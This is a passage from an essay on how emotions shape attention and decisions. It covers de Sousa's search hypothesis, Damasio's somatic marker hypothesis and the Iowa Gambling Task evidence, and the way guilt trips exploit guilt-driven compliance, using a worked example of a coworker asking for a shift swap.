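Simon also tried to explain why dealing with other people is so emotional. Other people are the part of our surroundings that changes fastest and matters most to us, so we learn many cues, such as a sigh or a silence, that can make us stop and attend to someone. We also learn to predict people, which makes interruptions rarer. Simon mentions that experienced salesmen find their customers less stressful, though the customers may not have had the same practice.

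### De Sousa and the search hypothesis

Ronald de Sousa connected emotions with the frame problem in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). An enormous number of things follow logically from what a person knows, and logic doesn't determine which of them to think about. De Sousa proposed that emotions do this by controlling salience. While an emotion lasts, it limits the information a person takes in, the conclusions they draw and the options they consider. People learn which emotions suit which situations from what de Sousa called paradigm scenarios, many of them in childhood, so what stands out to an adult depends partly on early experience.

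Dylan Evans developed this into the search hypothesis, the claim that emotions help reasoning by limiting which options and consequences a person considers. Evans pictured a decision as a tree. The first branches are the options, and these split into consequences and further consequences. Anyone searching the tree needs a strategy for choosing which branch to follow first and a test for when to stop. Evans thought emotions supply both. The test could be a somatic marker, Antonio Damasio's term for a bodily signal, learned from experience, that tags an option as good or bad. If an option feels bad enough, the person drops it.

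In *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* (2016), Ransom points out that Evans never explains how emotions determine which option a person explores first. If people start with the option that arouses the strongest feeling, they would need to have that feeling before working out the option's consequences, since the emotion is supposed to save them that work. This is possible when they have faced a similar choice before, but it is harder to see how it could work for a new one.

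Ransom also doubts that emotions could do all the filtering, even in a familiar situation. Most people never consider travelling to work by private helicopter because they don't have one, not because the idea feels bad. Many decisions arouse too little feeling to rule out any options. People also watch horror films and give up cigarettes, so they don't simply avoid what feels bad and pursue what feels good. These are good reasons to think that emotions work alongside habit, knowledge and rules of thumb. Evans and de Sousa could accept that without changing their views much.

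### Can emotions tell people what situation they are in?

Ransom's main objection is that a person must first recognise what kind of situation they are in. A shopper in a supermarket should attend to having no milk at home, but not if an earthquake starts. Ransom argues that emotions can't identify the situation, because how people feel about a thing already depends on it. A knife is a useful tool to someone making dinner but a threat when a stranger is holding it. An exam feels different to students who have studied for it and students who haven't. Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards are disgusting in themselves. So a person must recognise the situation before the right emotion can arise, and whatever process recognises it has already done the difficult part of selecting what to attend to.

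Ransom argues that very few things affect people in the same way regardless of the situation. A rabbit that sees a hawk diving will run, whatever it was doing before, which might suggest that some emotions don't depend on the situation. But Ransom considers bolting closer to a reflex than to an intelligent response.

The earthquake seems to me a better case for the other side than the rabbit. The shopper gets frightened, forgets about the milk and looks for shelter. Fear appears to have moved her from one situation to another. Ransom would say she had already recognised the shaking as dangerous. But that recognition is an appraisal, which many theorists count as part of the emotion. If they are right, her fear helped to identify the situation, though only by drawing on what she knew about earthquakes. If an emotion is only the feeling that follows, Ransom is right. On either view, someone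 who can change how a person understands a situation can change what that person feels and then notices. For example, Mara could see a request to swap shifts as a matter of scheduling or as a test of friendship.

### Does the help depend on ignoring what one knows?

De Sousa, like some other philosophers, compares emotions to perceptions. A pencil standing in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, because the visual system is partly sealed off from what a person knows. De Sousa thought that emotions are temporarily sealed off in a similar way, and that they can narrow down a decision quickly because they don't draw on everything the person believes.

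Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, argues that most of the help emotions give doesn't depend on their being sealed off from what a person knows. An emotion feels good or bad and presents its object as good or bad, and this is enough to draw attention to the object, whether the emotion began with a reflex or with careful thought. Sealing may save a fraction of a second, which matters if there is a snake on the path. In many emergencies, though, it would make things worse. Tom needs to know where the extinguisher is, and a process sealed off from his memory couldn't use that knowledge.

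According to Majeed, sealing mainly stops a person's beliefs from overriding the emotion. Majeed imagines a woman who thinks that a good life consists in appreciating beauty wherever one finds it. Walking down a dark alley, she would like to admire the lamplight on the wet pavement, but fear makes her listen to an unfamiliar noise behind her. She is probably better off because her belief about the good life can't override her fear. Sealing can also harm people. A man brought up to be jealous may be unable to stop watching for signs of infidelity, even when he knows that his jealousy is ruining his relationships.

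The philosopher Karen Jones raises a related worry that emotions can be quick or well suited to a person's present circumstances, but not both. A fast response that evolved to deal with snakes won't be much use in an office. Majeed argues in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?* that emotions can be both, because learning can influence even a fast mechanism. This seems right about Simon's soldier, who wasn't born with a response to aircraft. It also means people can learn bad responses that are just as fast. Someone whose parent always sulked when refused something may, as an adult, feel guilty about refusing a request before having time to ask whether it was reasonable.

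### What experiments on attention have found

Psychologists have mostly tested the early part of the sequence, in which something emotional captures and holds attention. In the dot-probe task, a common experiment, an emotional picture and a neutral one appear briefly on a screen. A target then replaces one of them, and the participant responds to it as fast as possible. If people respond faster when the target replaces the emotional picture, their attention was probably already there. In other spatial cueing tasks, a picture appears before the target, in the same place or a different one. In another kind of task, participants search for one item while a conspicuous but irrelevant one, such as an angry face, competes for their attention.

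*Attention bias for facial expressions of emotion* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of such experiments. It measures effects with Hedges's *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. When the expression on the face was irrelevant to the task, the average effect was 0.08 across 160 cases. In another 25 cases, the expression was relevant because participants were looking for something that stood out, and the emotional face did. The average effect in those cases was 0.41. The researchers conclude that emotional faces don't attract attention when they are irrelevant to what a person is doing, but add that photographs of actors without any context may be too dull to be a fair test.

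Other emotional material has larger effects, at least for some people. Pool, Brosch and colleagues (2016), in *Attentional Bias for Positive Emotional Stimuli*, combined 243 studies of 9,120 healthy participants and found an average effect of 0.26 for pleasant pictures compared with neutral ones. The effect was larger when a picture related to a participant's current concerns, such as food for someone who was hungry. An earlier meta-analysis, *Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (2007), reports an effect of 0.45 for threats in anxious people and none in people who weren't anxious.

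These results fit the view that a display of emotion captures attention when it bears on what the person is doing, wants or worries about, and count against the idea that any such display does so automatically. They are much weaker evidence about the search hypothesis, because a student who glances at a photograph of a frightened face need not be frightened, and the speed at which she presses a key doesn't show which options she would consider in an important decision. Majeed acknowledges that researchers have not yet worked out how emotional effects on attention relate to the selection of options. The claim that guilt or fear hides options from a person therefore rests more on everyday experience than on these experiments.

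### Is it reasonable to attend to what stands out?

Watzl argues in *The Rationality of Salience* that even a rational person cannot set aside any influence emotions have on attention and attend only to what there is good reason to attend to. To find out what deserves attention, they would have to consider the reasons for attending to each thing, which itself takes attention. They would then need to decide which reasons to consider first, and would never get started. Watzl concludes that people are entitled to attend to what stands out, unless they have a reason not to or something has distorted what stands out. We similarly trust our eyesight until we have grounds for doubt.

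One objection is that being unable to avoid something may excuse you for doing it but doesn't entitle you to do it. Watzl replies that if we weren't entitled to rely on salience, we wouldn't be entitled to any of our decisions, since all of them depend on it. That may not persuade a determined sceptic, but Watzl also argues, more reassuringly, that what stands out is usually worth attending to. People tend to notice things that are surprising, that relate to their current task, or that have rewarded them in the past. We would normally want an explosion or a crying child to distract us from our work.

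The entitlement Watzl describes covers only looking at the salient thing, and a person who looks at it may still decide that it doesn't matter. The entitlement also doesn't depend on emotion. Watzl argues that any agent needs some way of setting its attention by default, whether or not feelings are involved, and bright colours and sudden movements can attract us without arousing any emotion. This weakens de Sousa's claim a little, because the fact that people need salience doesn't show that they need emotions.

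In *Emotional Insight* (2013), the philosopher Michael Brady focuses on what happens after an emotion has captured someone's attention. Suppose a noise downstairs frightens you while you are in bed. You lie still, listen for another noise, and try to remember whether you locked the door. Brady argues that emotions are valuable because they keep our attention on something and so prompt us to look for reasons to think the emotion is accurate or mistaken. On this view, your fear is not good evidence of a burglar, but it gets you to look for evidence, and what you find should replace the fear as your reason for calling the police or going back to sleep.

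This is an attractive account of how someone could check an emotion without ignoring it, but the emotion may also influence what the search finds. A frightened person notices every creak and forgets that the house creaks every night. So the search works best when the person has time for the feeling to fade, or can find something that settles the question whatever they feel, such as a locked door.

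### When someone else supplies the cue

Mara's colleague asks her again to cover the weekend. Left to herself, Mara might think of six options: take the shift, refuse, work half of it, offer to swap it for one of the colleague's later shifts, suggest somebody who hasn't worked a weekend lately, or say the manager should sort it out. Then the colleague says her daughter has a swimming competition on Saturday, and asks Mara to picture the girl looking along the rows of parents and not finding her mother.

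If the picture works, Mara now sees only two options, taking the shift or letting the girl down. She stops considering the swap, which would also have got the mother to the competition. She doesn't wonder whether the girl's father could go, how long her colleague has known the date, or whether saying yes a third time will lead to a fourth request. She also forgets how tired she is.

This can change her answer even if her guilt is fairly mild. Suppose 20 of the 30 points against the shift come from the exhaustion of working three weekends in a row. If she doesn't think of the exhaustion, she counts only 10 points against the shift, so a third as much guilt is enough to change her answer.

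The colleague may only have mentioned a relevant fact. The girl's disappointment would be real, and Mara might reasonably want to know about it. But the colleague could also exaggerate, by saying that the girl has cried every night this week. Or she could keep drawing Mara's attention back to the girl. Whenever Mara starts to ask about a swap, the colleague could mention the girl's face again, show a photo, or say that she needs an answer now. Simon's point about persistent triggers applies here, because each reminder interrupts Mara just as she starts to work out a response to the last one.

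Mara isn't irrational to attend to the girl. Watzl thinks people who deliberately engineer what stands out to others exploit a rational capacity. Whether that makes the influence manipulative is a further question. If Mara noticed that the photo came out each time she mentioned a swap, she would have a reason to discount how much the girl's disappointment stands out. She could also, as Brady describes, look for reasons that bear on her guilt, starting with whether she ever promised to help. But with the photo in front of her, she is more likely to think of reasons to feel guilty, such as having no plans.

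Once she agrees, the guilt goes away and she starts to remember her other options. She may think of the swap on the bus home. By then her colleague has probably told the girl that she'll be there, so backing out really would let the child down.

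## Do emotions improve decisions? The experimental evidence

Guilt kept Mara from thinking of options that she remembered on the bus home, but a lack of emotion may also make decisions worse. The best-known evidence for this comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients who had been intelligent and successful before the damage. Afterwards their intelligence, memory and language were still normal, but they had trouble planning even a day's work, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and social standing. They also showed little emotion in situations where most people would show a lot. Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion was an important cause of their bad decisions.

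### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation relies on somatic markers, the learned bodily signals that Evans borrowed for the search hypothesis. Suppose Priya lends money to a cousin who never pays it back, and a year later another relative asks her for a loan. On Damasio's account, roughly this happens:

1. When Priya realises that her cousin won't pay, she gets upset, and her body changes. Her stomach tightens, for example.
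2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex records a link between lending to relatives and that bodily state.
3. When the second relative asks, she remembers the unpaid loan, and the link brings back a similar state. Sometimes her body really changes again. Sometimes only the brain areas that register the body become active, as if it had changed.
4. The unpleasant state occurs together with the thought of lending the money, which marks that option as bad.
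5. She rejects the option or becomes wary of it, and has less left to think about.

Priya may notice a bad feeling about the loan, or the signal may influence her without her being aware. Someone with ventromedial damage would remember the unpaid loan just as well but wouldn't get the signal. Damasio thinks such a person either has to compare all the options by logic alone, which is slow and often goes wrong, or chooses impulsively.

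Damasio and his colleagues tested whether these patients lack the bodily reactions. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and is a common sign of emotional arousal. The patients reacted normally to a loud noise but not to pictures of disasters or mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with brain damage outside the frontal lobes did react to the pictures.

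### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group designed the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce the patients' difficulties in a laboratory. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks, one at a time. The player wins money on every card, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player what the payoffs are or that the game ends after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win per card | Wins over ten cards | Penalties over ten cards | Net result |
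|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, in five penalties | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250, in one penalty | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250, in smaller, more frequent penalties | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250, in larger, rarer penalties | +$250 |

Someone who drew all 100 cards from the $100 decks would lose about $2,500, which is more than the loan. This is hard to calculate during the game. The researchers asked people with excellent memories to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even they couldn't give net figures for the decks.

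The researchers compared 44 healthy people with six ventromedial patients. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved towards the $50 decks, and had settled on them by about halfway. They finished with a profit. The patients kept drawing mainly from the $100 decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

In a later experiment the researchers also measured skin conductance in the few seconds before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and this reaction grew as the game went on. The patients had no such reaction before drawing, although they reacted normally when they lost money.

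Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what the players knew. They reported that healthy players started to prefer the good decks, and to sweat when about to choose a bad one, before they could say which decks were bad. On average, these players had a hunch by about the 50th card and understood the game by about the 80th. Several patients also worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

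### How much do the players know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had said. The original researchers had only asked them to describe what was going on and how they felt about the game, so a player who half suspected that deck B was bad might not have mentioned it.

Maia and McClelland therefore asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. At every interruption, including the first, most students named one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Nearly all those who were choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. Another 20 students answered the original, vaguer questions, and their results matched those of the original study, so the difference seems to come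 from the questions.

"So far" matters because the $100 decks pay best at the beginning. But Maia and McClelland (2005) also found that at least 80% of the students knew by the 50th card that the $50 decks were better. That is about when the original players were supposedly getting their first hunches. Healthy players may therefore sweat before choosing a bad deck because they already know it is bad.

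Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that under the hypothesis players need an emotional signal to choose well, even if they know which decks are bad. Patients who know which decks are bad but choose them anyway seem to be missing something other than knowledge. This is a fair defence of what Damasio wrote in 1996, but it gives up the more surprising claim that the body guides people before they know what to do. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review from 2025, still describes emotion as coming before explicit knowledge and contributing to it.

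Another possible explanation is that the patients learn to like the $100 decks and then have trouble changing the habit once the losses begin. The first nine cards in deck B win $100 each without a penalty, and the tenth loses $1,250. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Ventromedial patients then did about as well as healthy people. If players need somatic markers to choose well and these patients had none, the patients should still have done badly.

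Bechara and colleagues replied that people need a "stop" signal to abandon a habit, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland doubt that the signal has to involve the body. The ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also makes it hard to change habits. The rearranged decks seem to me the strongest evidence against the original hypothesis. The reply could save a narrower version, in which emotional signals help people give up something that no longer works. That would still be important in everyday decisions, but it is less than Damasio proposed.

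### What sweating shows

Dunn and colleagues noted in a 2006 review that most of the evidence for somatic markers comes from this one task, so problems with it matter a great deal.

One problem is that the bad decks in the original game also have the biggest swings between wins and losses. When another group changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the biggest swings, players sweated more before choosing the good decks but still chose them. Damasio and his colleagues suggested that these players were having a positive reaction. That is possible, but skin conductance measures only how aroused someone is. A racing heart and damp hands could be a sign to choose a deck or to avoid it, so a player would need another signal to know which.

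It is also hard to tell why someone has scored badly. Both sides of the debate accept that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area higher up and further out that is important for working memory, can also do badly. Retesting the same person is not an easy way to check a score, because someone who has played once may remember that the $100 decks lose money overall. These problems also matter in practice. According to Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, a standardised version of the task has been available since 2007 for assessing decision-making in 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions.

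Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies of skin conductance in the task. Five hadn't measured reactions before the choice, and few reported following standard procedures. Across 15 studies, people who sweated more before choosing tended to play better. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in sweating accounted for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the differences in performance.

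Even that modest correlation may not be evidence for somatic markers. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, point out that most studies averaged each player's sweating over the whole game and then compared players. Someone who sweats more throughout may just be concentrating harder. Testing Damasio's idea requires looking at what players do after sweating more than they usually do.

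They did this with 4,900 choices by 49 players from an earlier experiment. Early in the game, a rise of one standard deviation above a player's own average increased the odds of then choosing a risky deck by 14%, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. The effect was detectable only for about the first 30 cards, although the evidence that it changed during the game fell just short of statistical significance.

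At first, sweating tended to come before the mistake that somatic markers are supposed to prevent. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that players may later learn to treat the signal as a warning, which would fit Damasio's theory, but the later choices in their data don't clearly show this. Reactions to actual wins and losses are also inconsistent. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023), players sweated more after losses in one experiment and more after gains in another.

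The patients still give some reason to think that people need emotions to make good personal decisions. The evidence that emotions help through signals from the body is much weaker.

### A game in which the patients did better

Damasio described a patient with ventromedial prefrontal damage who drove safely across a patch of ice where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. The patient knew that braking was a mistake and, with no fear to interfere, didn't brake.

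Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, tested whether a lack of emotion could also improve financial decisions. They gave each participant $20, payable later as a gift certificate, and offered 20 rounds of the same gamble. In each round, the participant could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for tails and nothing for heads. Investing therefore returned $1.25 on average, versus $1 for keeping the money. A person who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

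The researchers recruited 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, seven patients with damage to other brain areas, and 19 healthy people.

| | Emotion-related damage | Healthy | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

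Luck exaggerated the differences in earnings. Given how often each group invested, we would expect about $24.20 for the patients with emotion-related damage, $22.90 for the healthy people and $23.00 for the patients with other damage. The investment rates are therefore better evidence than the earnings. All three groups invested often at first, but the healthy people and the patients with other damage became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing, while the patients with emotion-related damage hardly changed.

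The same patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The two results are compatible because a loss gives players new information only in the card game. They don't know the odds at the start, so a $1,250 penalty is evidence about deck B, and a player who becomes wary of that deck is learning. In the coin game, players know the odds and past tosses don't affect the next one, so the same wariness after a loss makes them turn down a good bet.

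The patients seem to react to losses, but the reaction has less influence on what they do next. A simpler explanation of both results would be that they don't mind losing, which would make them take too many risks in the card game and, by luck, the right number in the coin game. But ventromedial patients do sweat when they lose money. They also did badly in a version of the card game in which the penalties came first and the rewards were unpredictable, which Damasio took as evidence that they weren't just insensitive to punishment. Only three of the 15 patients had damage to the amygdala, and four had damage to the insular or somatosensory areas, so the subgroups are too small to say with confidence which kind of damage makes the difference.

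### Emotions from an unrelated source

In both of these games the emotion comes from the game itself. Incidental emotions come from something unrelated to the choice, so any influence they have on it is probably unhelpful. In studies that Lerner and colleagues describe in their review, researchers made some participants sad and then offered them a choice between money now and more money in three months. To avoid the wait, the typical sad participant accepted between 13% and 34% less than the typical neutral participant. For example, if the neutral person would have settled for $50 now, the sad person would have taken between $33 and $43.50.

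Lerner and colleagues' explanation is that sadness is about loss and makes people want a quick reward to replace what they have lost. Disgusted participants were as patient as neutral ones, so feeling bad in general can't explain the impatience. In other experiments, sadness made people accept less for things they owned and pay more for new things, as if they welcomed any change. Disgust lowered both prices, perhaps because disgusted people want to get rid of things and avoid taking in new ones.

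It is less clear how well such results replicate. The findings about patience come from Lerner's own group, and independent replications would make them more convincing. A similar claim about risk has a worse record. In *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, Raghunathan and Pham (1999) found that sad people preferred risky options with high rewards and anxious people preferred safe options with low rewards. The choices were hypothetical, and the effect shrank when participants chose for someone else. The large film-clip experiment described earlier, which used real money, found no such effect. It didn't measure patience, so the findings about sadness and waiting could still be right.

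An emotion may influence a judgment more when it is connected with the question being judged. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and others gave a representative sample of Americans one of two real news stories. One was about the threat of anthrax and frightened people, and the other was about celebrations of the attacks and made them angry. The frightened group saw more risk in the world, including risks unrelated to terrorism, while the angry group saw less risk and supported harsher policies against suspected terrorists. But in *State anxiety by itself does not change political attitudes* (2022), researchers made people anxious by threatening them with electric shocks, and they sweated more but didn't change their politics. The two experiments measured different attitudes, so the second isn't a failed replication of the first, but it suggests that fear doesn't always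 make people more hawkish or cautious about politics.

### When an emotion is a good guide

These experiments suggest that an emotion is most likely to improve a decision when it reflects relevant past experience, when the feedback in that experience was accurate, and when the choice itself caused the emotion.

An emotion about the choice at hand doesn't always improve the decision. If Shiv and colleagues are right, the healthy people in the coin game were nervous about the next gamble because of their last loss, which had no bearing on it. Likewise, Priya's bad feeling about lending to a second relative is useful if that relative is as unreliable as her cousin, but not if the relative has always repaid her, because then she is reacting to her cousin.

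Experience can also be relevant but misleading. Anyone who judged deck B by its first nine cards would think it was the best deck, and their feelings about it would be no better informed than their beliefs. People can give misleading feedback on purpose, too. Suppose Mara's colleague is delighted whenever Mara takes a shift and doesn't speak to her for days when she refuses. Mara will learn to feel good about agreeing and uneasy about refusing. Although she can accurately predict her colleague's behavior from these feelings, they will be a poor guide to whether she should work another weekend, because her colleague thanks her immediately and the exhaustion comes later.

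Mara could correct this by refusing a few times and seeing what happens. The colleague might sulk for a day and then ask someone else. But if her unease always makes her agree, she never finds that out, and the unease keeps seeming justified.

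## Guilt: how it repairs relationships and how it is used to gain compliance

Mara's unease about refusing her colleague could be fear or guilt. It is fear if she dreads three days of silence, and guilt if she thinks she would be treating her colleague badly. According to *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, people feel guilty when they think they have broken one of their own moral standards and harmed somebody by doing so. They can also feel guilty in advance about something they might do.

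### Guilt, shame and regret

Suppose Ben forgets to collect a friend from hospital, and she waits outside for two hours in the cold. He feels guilty if he thinks about what he did to her, but ashamed if he thinks about what sort of person would do that. Psychologists commonly distinguish the two emotions by saying that guilt is about an act and shame is about the whole person. Ben can apologise for what he did or make up for it, but if he feels like a worthless friend, he may just want to hide.

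Regret needn't involve anyone else. Ben can regret buying an expensive coat that doesn't suit him, but he would normally feel guilty about it only if he had wronged someone, for example by spending money he owed his sister.

People also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Survivors of an accident sometimes feel guilty because they lived and others died. Their guilt is misplaced, but it can be as painful as guilt about a real wrong and can make them just as eager to put things right.

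### What guilt is good for

The psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued in 1994 that guilt mainly protects relationships. They thought that we typically feel it after hurting someone close to us, and that it pushes us to repair the damage. Ben's guilt might lead him to apologise, cook his friend dinner and set an alarm for her next appointment. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* adds that people who expect to feel guilty about hurting someone are less likely to do it.

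Baumeister and his colleagues also thought that guilt gives people some influence over partners who have more power than they do. A grandmother can't make her grandson visit, but she can tell him how long the week has felt. This may be her only way to get him to take her wishes into account, so arousing guilt isn't always unfair.

Guilt can also make promises more credible, as Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) and as the branch manager example illustrates. This works only if the manager can't switch the guilt off. A manager who could stop feeling guilty whenever there was $500 to gain would be no more trustworthy than one who never felt guilty. But people who find it hard to switch off guilt also find it hard when somebody else has aroused it without good reason, so the most reliable partners may also be the easiest to exploit.

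Guilt can make people more considerate towards the person they wronged but less considerate towards others. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* describes an experiment in which guilty participants gave extra lottery tickets to the person they had wronged, but took them from a third person instead of giving up their own. If Mara had promised to spend the weekend with her sister, guilt towards her colleague might make her break that promise.

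### A model of guilt

The economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, turned the idea that guilt comes from disappointing people into a formula. In their model, you let someone down if your choice leaves them with less than they expected to get before the interaction started. A person with what they call simple guilt tries to maximise

utility = own payoff − sensitivity × let-down

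where the sensitivity is a number that says how much this person minds letting the other one down.

Guilt depends only on the part of the let-down that you could have prevented. Suppose Mara's colleague expected a weekend worth 100 points to her and got one worth 30, which left her 70 points short. If the pool cancelled half the races, so that the colleague would have been 20 points short whatever Mara did, Mara's guilt depends on the other 50.

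Guilt aside, taking the shift would leave Mara 30 points worse off than refusing. Suppose her sensitivity is 0.5, and she thinks that refusing would let her colleague down by 40 points. Refusing would then make her feel 0.5 × 40 = 20 points of guilt, which is less than 30, so she refuses. She would agree only if she thought the let-down was more than 60 points. Her colleague then says that she has been counting on Mara all week and that her daughter has talked about nothing else. If this raises Mara's estimate of the let-down to 80 points, refusing would make her feel 0.5 × 80 = 40 points of guilt, so she takes the shift.

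The colleague has changed only what Mara believes about the colleague's expectations, and the calculation is the same whether or not those expectations were reasonable or even real. A person who expects a great deal from everybody is easy to let down. The result also depends on whom the colleague asks. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.8 would take the shift without further talk, since 0.8 × 40 = 32.

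Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe guilt from blame, which depends on how much the other person thinks you meant to let them down. In their example, Cleo has $2 that either Ann or Bob can steal. Suppose both have a guilt sensitivity of 1.5. With simple guilt, Ann won't steal if she expects Bob not to, because she would gain $2 but suffer guilt worth 1.5 × 2 = $3. But Cleo sees only that her money is gone. If she thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to have taken it, she puts half the blame on Ann, whose guilt from blame is then worth $1.50, less than the $2 she gains by stealing. Someone with this kind of guilt would be easier to influence if it were clear who was responsible. Mara, for example, might find it easier to ignore a request sent to the whole team than one addressed to her.

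### Do people act on other people's expectations?

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested the idea with a game that resembles Frank's story about the branch manager. They anonymously paired students, whom we can call the owner and the manager. If the owner stayed out of the partnership, each got $5. If the owner went in, the manager could either take $14 and leave the owner with nothing, or roll a die and take $10. After a roll, the owner got nothing if the die came up one and $12 otherwise, an average of $10. An owner who got nothing couldn't tell whether the manager had rolled a one or refused to roll.

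A manager who cares only about money never rolls, but one who feels guilty about letting the owner down might, depending on what the manager thinks the owner expects. If the manager thinks the owner put the chance of a roll at 40%, the owner was expecting about $4, and not rolling lets the owner down by that amount. The guilt outweighs the extra $4 the manager gets by not rolling only if the manager's sensitivity to guilt is above 1. If the manager thinks the owner put the chance at 80%, not rolling lets the owner down by $8, and any sensitivity above 0.5 is enough. So managers who think owners expect more should roll more often.

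When nobody could send messages, 44% of managers rolled. Those who rolled guessed, on average, that owners had put the chance of a roll at 54%, and those who didn't guessed 40%. Managers who rolled gave higher average guesses in all five versions of the experiment. Letting managers write a note to the owner beforehand raised the proportion who rolled to 67%. Promises seemed to matter most. Across the two versions in which managers could write notes, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

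Charness and Dufwenberg also tried letting the owners write to the managers. This version is the most like a guilt trip, because the person who might be let down sends the message. Only 39% of managers rolled, which was no more than without messages. Yet the reported averages imply that these managers thought owners put the chance of a roll at about 58%, up from 46% without messages. With fewer than 50 managers in each version, the result could be due to chance, but it doesn't fit the theory well.

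People tend to assume that others think as they do (the false consensus effect), which is also a problem for the main result. A manager who was going to roll anyway may assume that the owner expected it. The manager's intention would then explain the belief, and guilt would play no part.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, avoided this problem by telling each manager what the owner had guessed. The owners hadn't known that the managers would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. In a game almost identical to the original, with 44 pairs, owners whose managers rolled had put the chance of a roll at 42% on average, compared with 46% for owners whose managers didn't roll. Ellingsen and colleagues ran two more experiments, one in which students divided money with a stranger and another in which they decided how much of an investment to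 pay back. In all three experiments, the correlation between one person's expectations and the other's generosity was close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.09.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the model, at least among strangers. They don't settle what happens between colleagues or friends. The guesses were about how people in the other room would usually behave, and expecting most people to be generous is different from counting on a particular person. Also, if Baumeister and his colleagues are right, guilt is strongest between people who have a relationship, and these students were strangers.

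Another possible reason promises work is that people simply prefer to keep their word. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, concluded this from an experiment designed to separate the two explanations, in which changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises. But Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found that the way people give their word matters. When managers could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, they behaved much as if they couldn't send messages at all. Fear of what the experimenters would think probably doesn't explain the original result, because *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports nearly identical behaviour when the experimenters couldn't tell who had done what.

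On this evidence, Mara is more likely to agree if her colleague reminds her of a promise than if the colleague tells her how much she was hoping for. Mara never made a promise, but her colleague might still say, "You told me I could always ask you," and hope that Mara takes this as a promise to say yes.

### How a guilt trip works

A guilt trip usually does three things, though a sigh can sometimes do all of them at once. In Mara's case it might go like this:

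1. The colleague asserts a harm or a debt. She says that her daughter will be heartbroken, or that she covered for Mara in March.
2. She makes Mara responsible for it. "She'd have her mum there if you would just do this for me."
3. She offers one act as relief. If Mara takes the shift, everything will be all right.

Any of these can be false. The daughter may be only slightly disappointed, or Mara may have already returned the favour from March twice. The harm may be real but not Mara's responsibility, since the manager draws up the rota. If Mara refuses, she fails to prevent a disappointment but doesn't cause it, and she has no special duty to prevent it.

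The offer of relief is often false because it leaves out other ways to help, such as the swap that guilt made Mara forget. Suppose that she would lose 10 points by swapping and that a swap wouldn't let her colleague down at all. If she believes refusing would let her colleague down by 80 points, she loses 40 points by refusing, 30 by taking the shift and 10 by swapping. She should swap even if she feels very guilty, so the colleague gets her way only if Mara overlooks this option. The relief may also be brief if the colleague makes another request in a fortnight.

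Sometimes everything the colleague says is true. If Mara had promised to work on Saturday and then changed her mind because she wanted to sleep in, her colleague could fairly tell her that the girl was upset, that Mara had caused it and that she should keep her word. Mara's guilt would be fitting, and most people would call this a justified complaint. It could still become a guilt trip if the colleague kept bringing it up for a month, because the guilt would by then be out of proportion to a missed shift.

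The colleague doesn't need Mara to believe all of this. Greenspan's account suggests that the discomfort of guilt gives people a reason to end it even if they reject the accusation.

### Experiments on guilt and compliance

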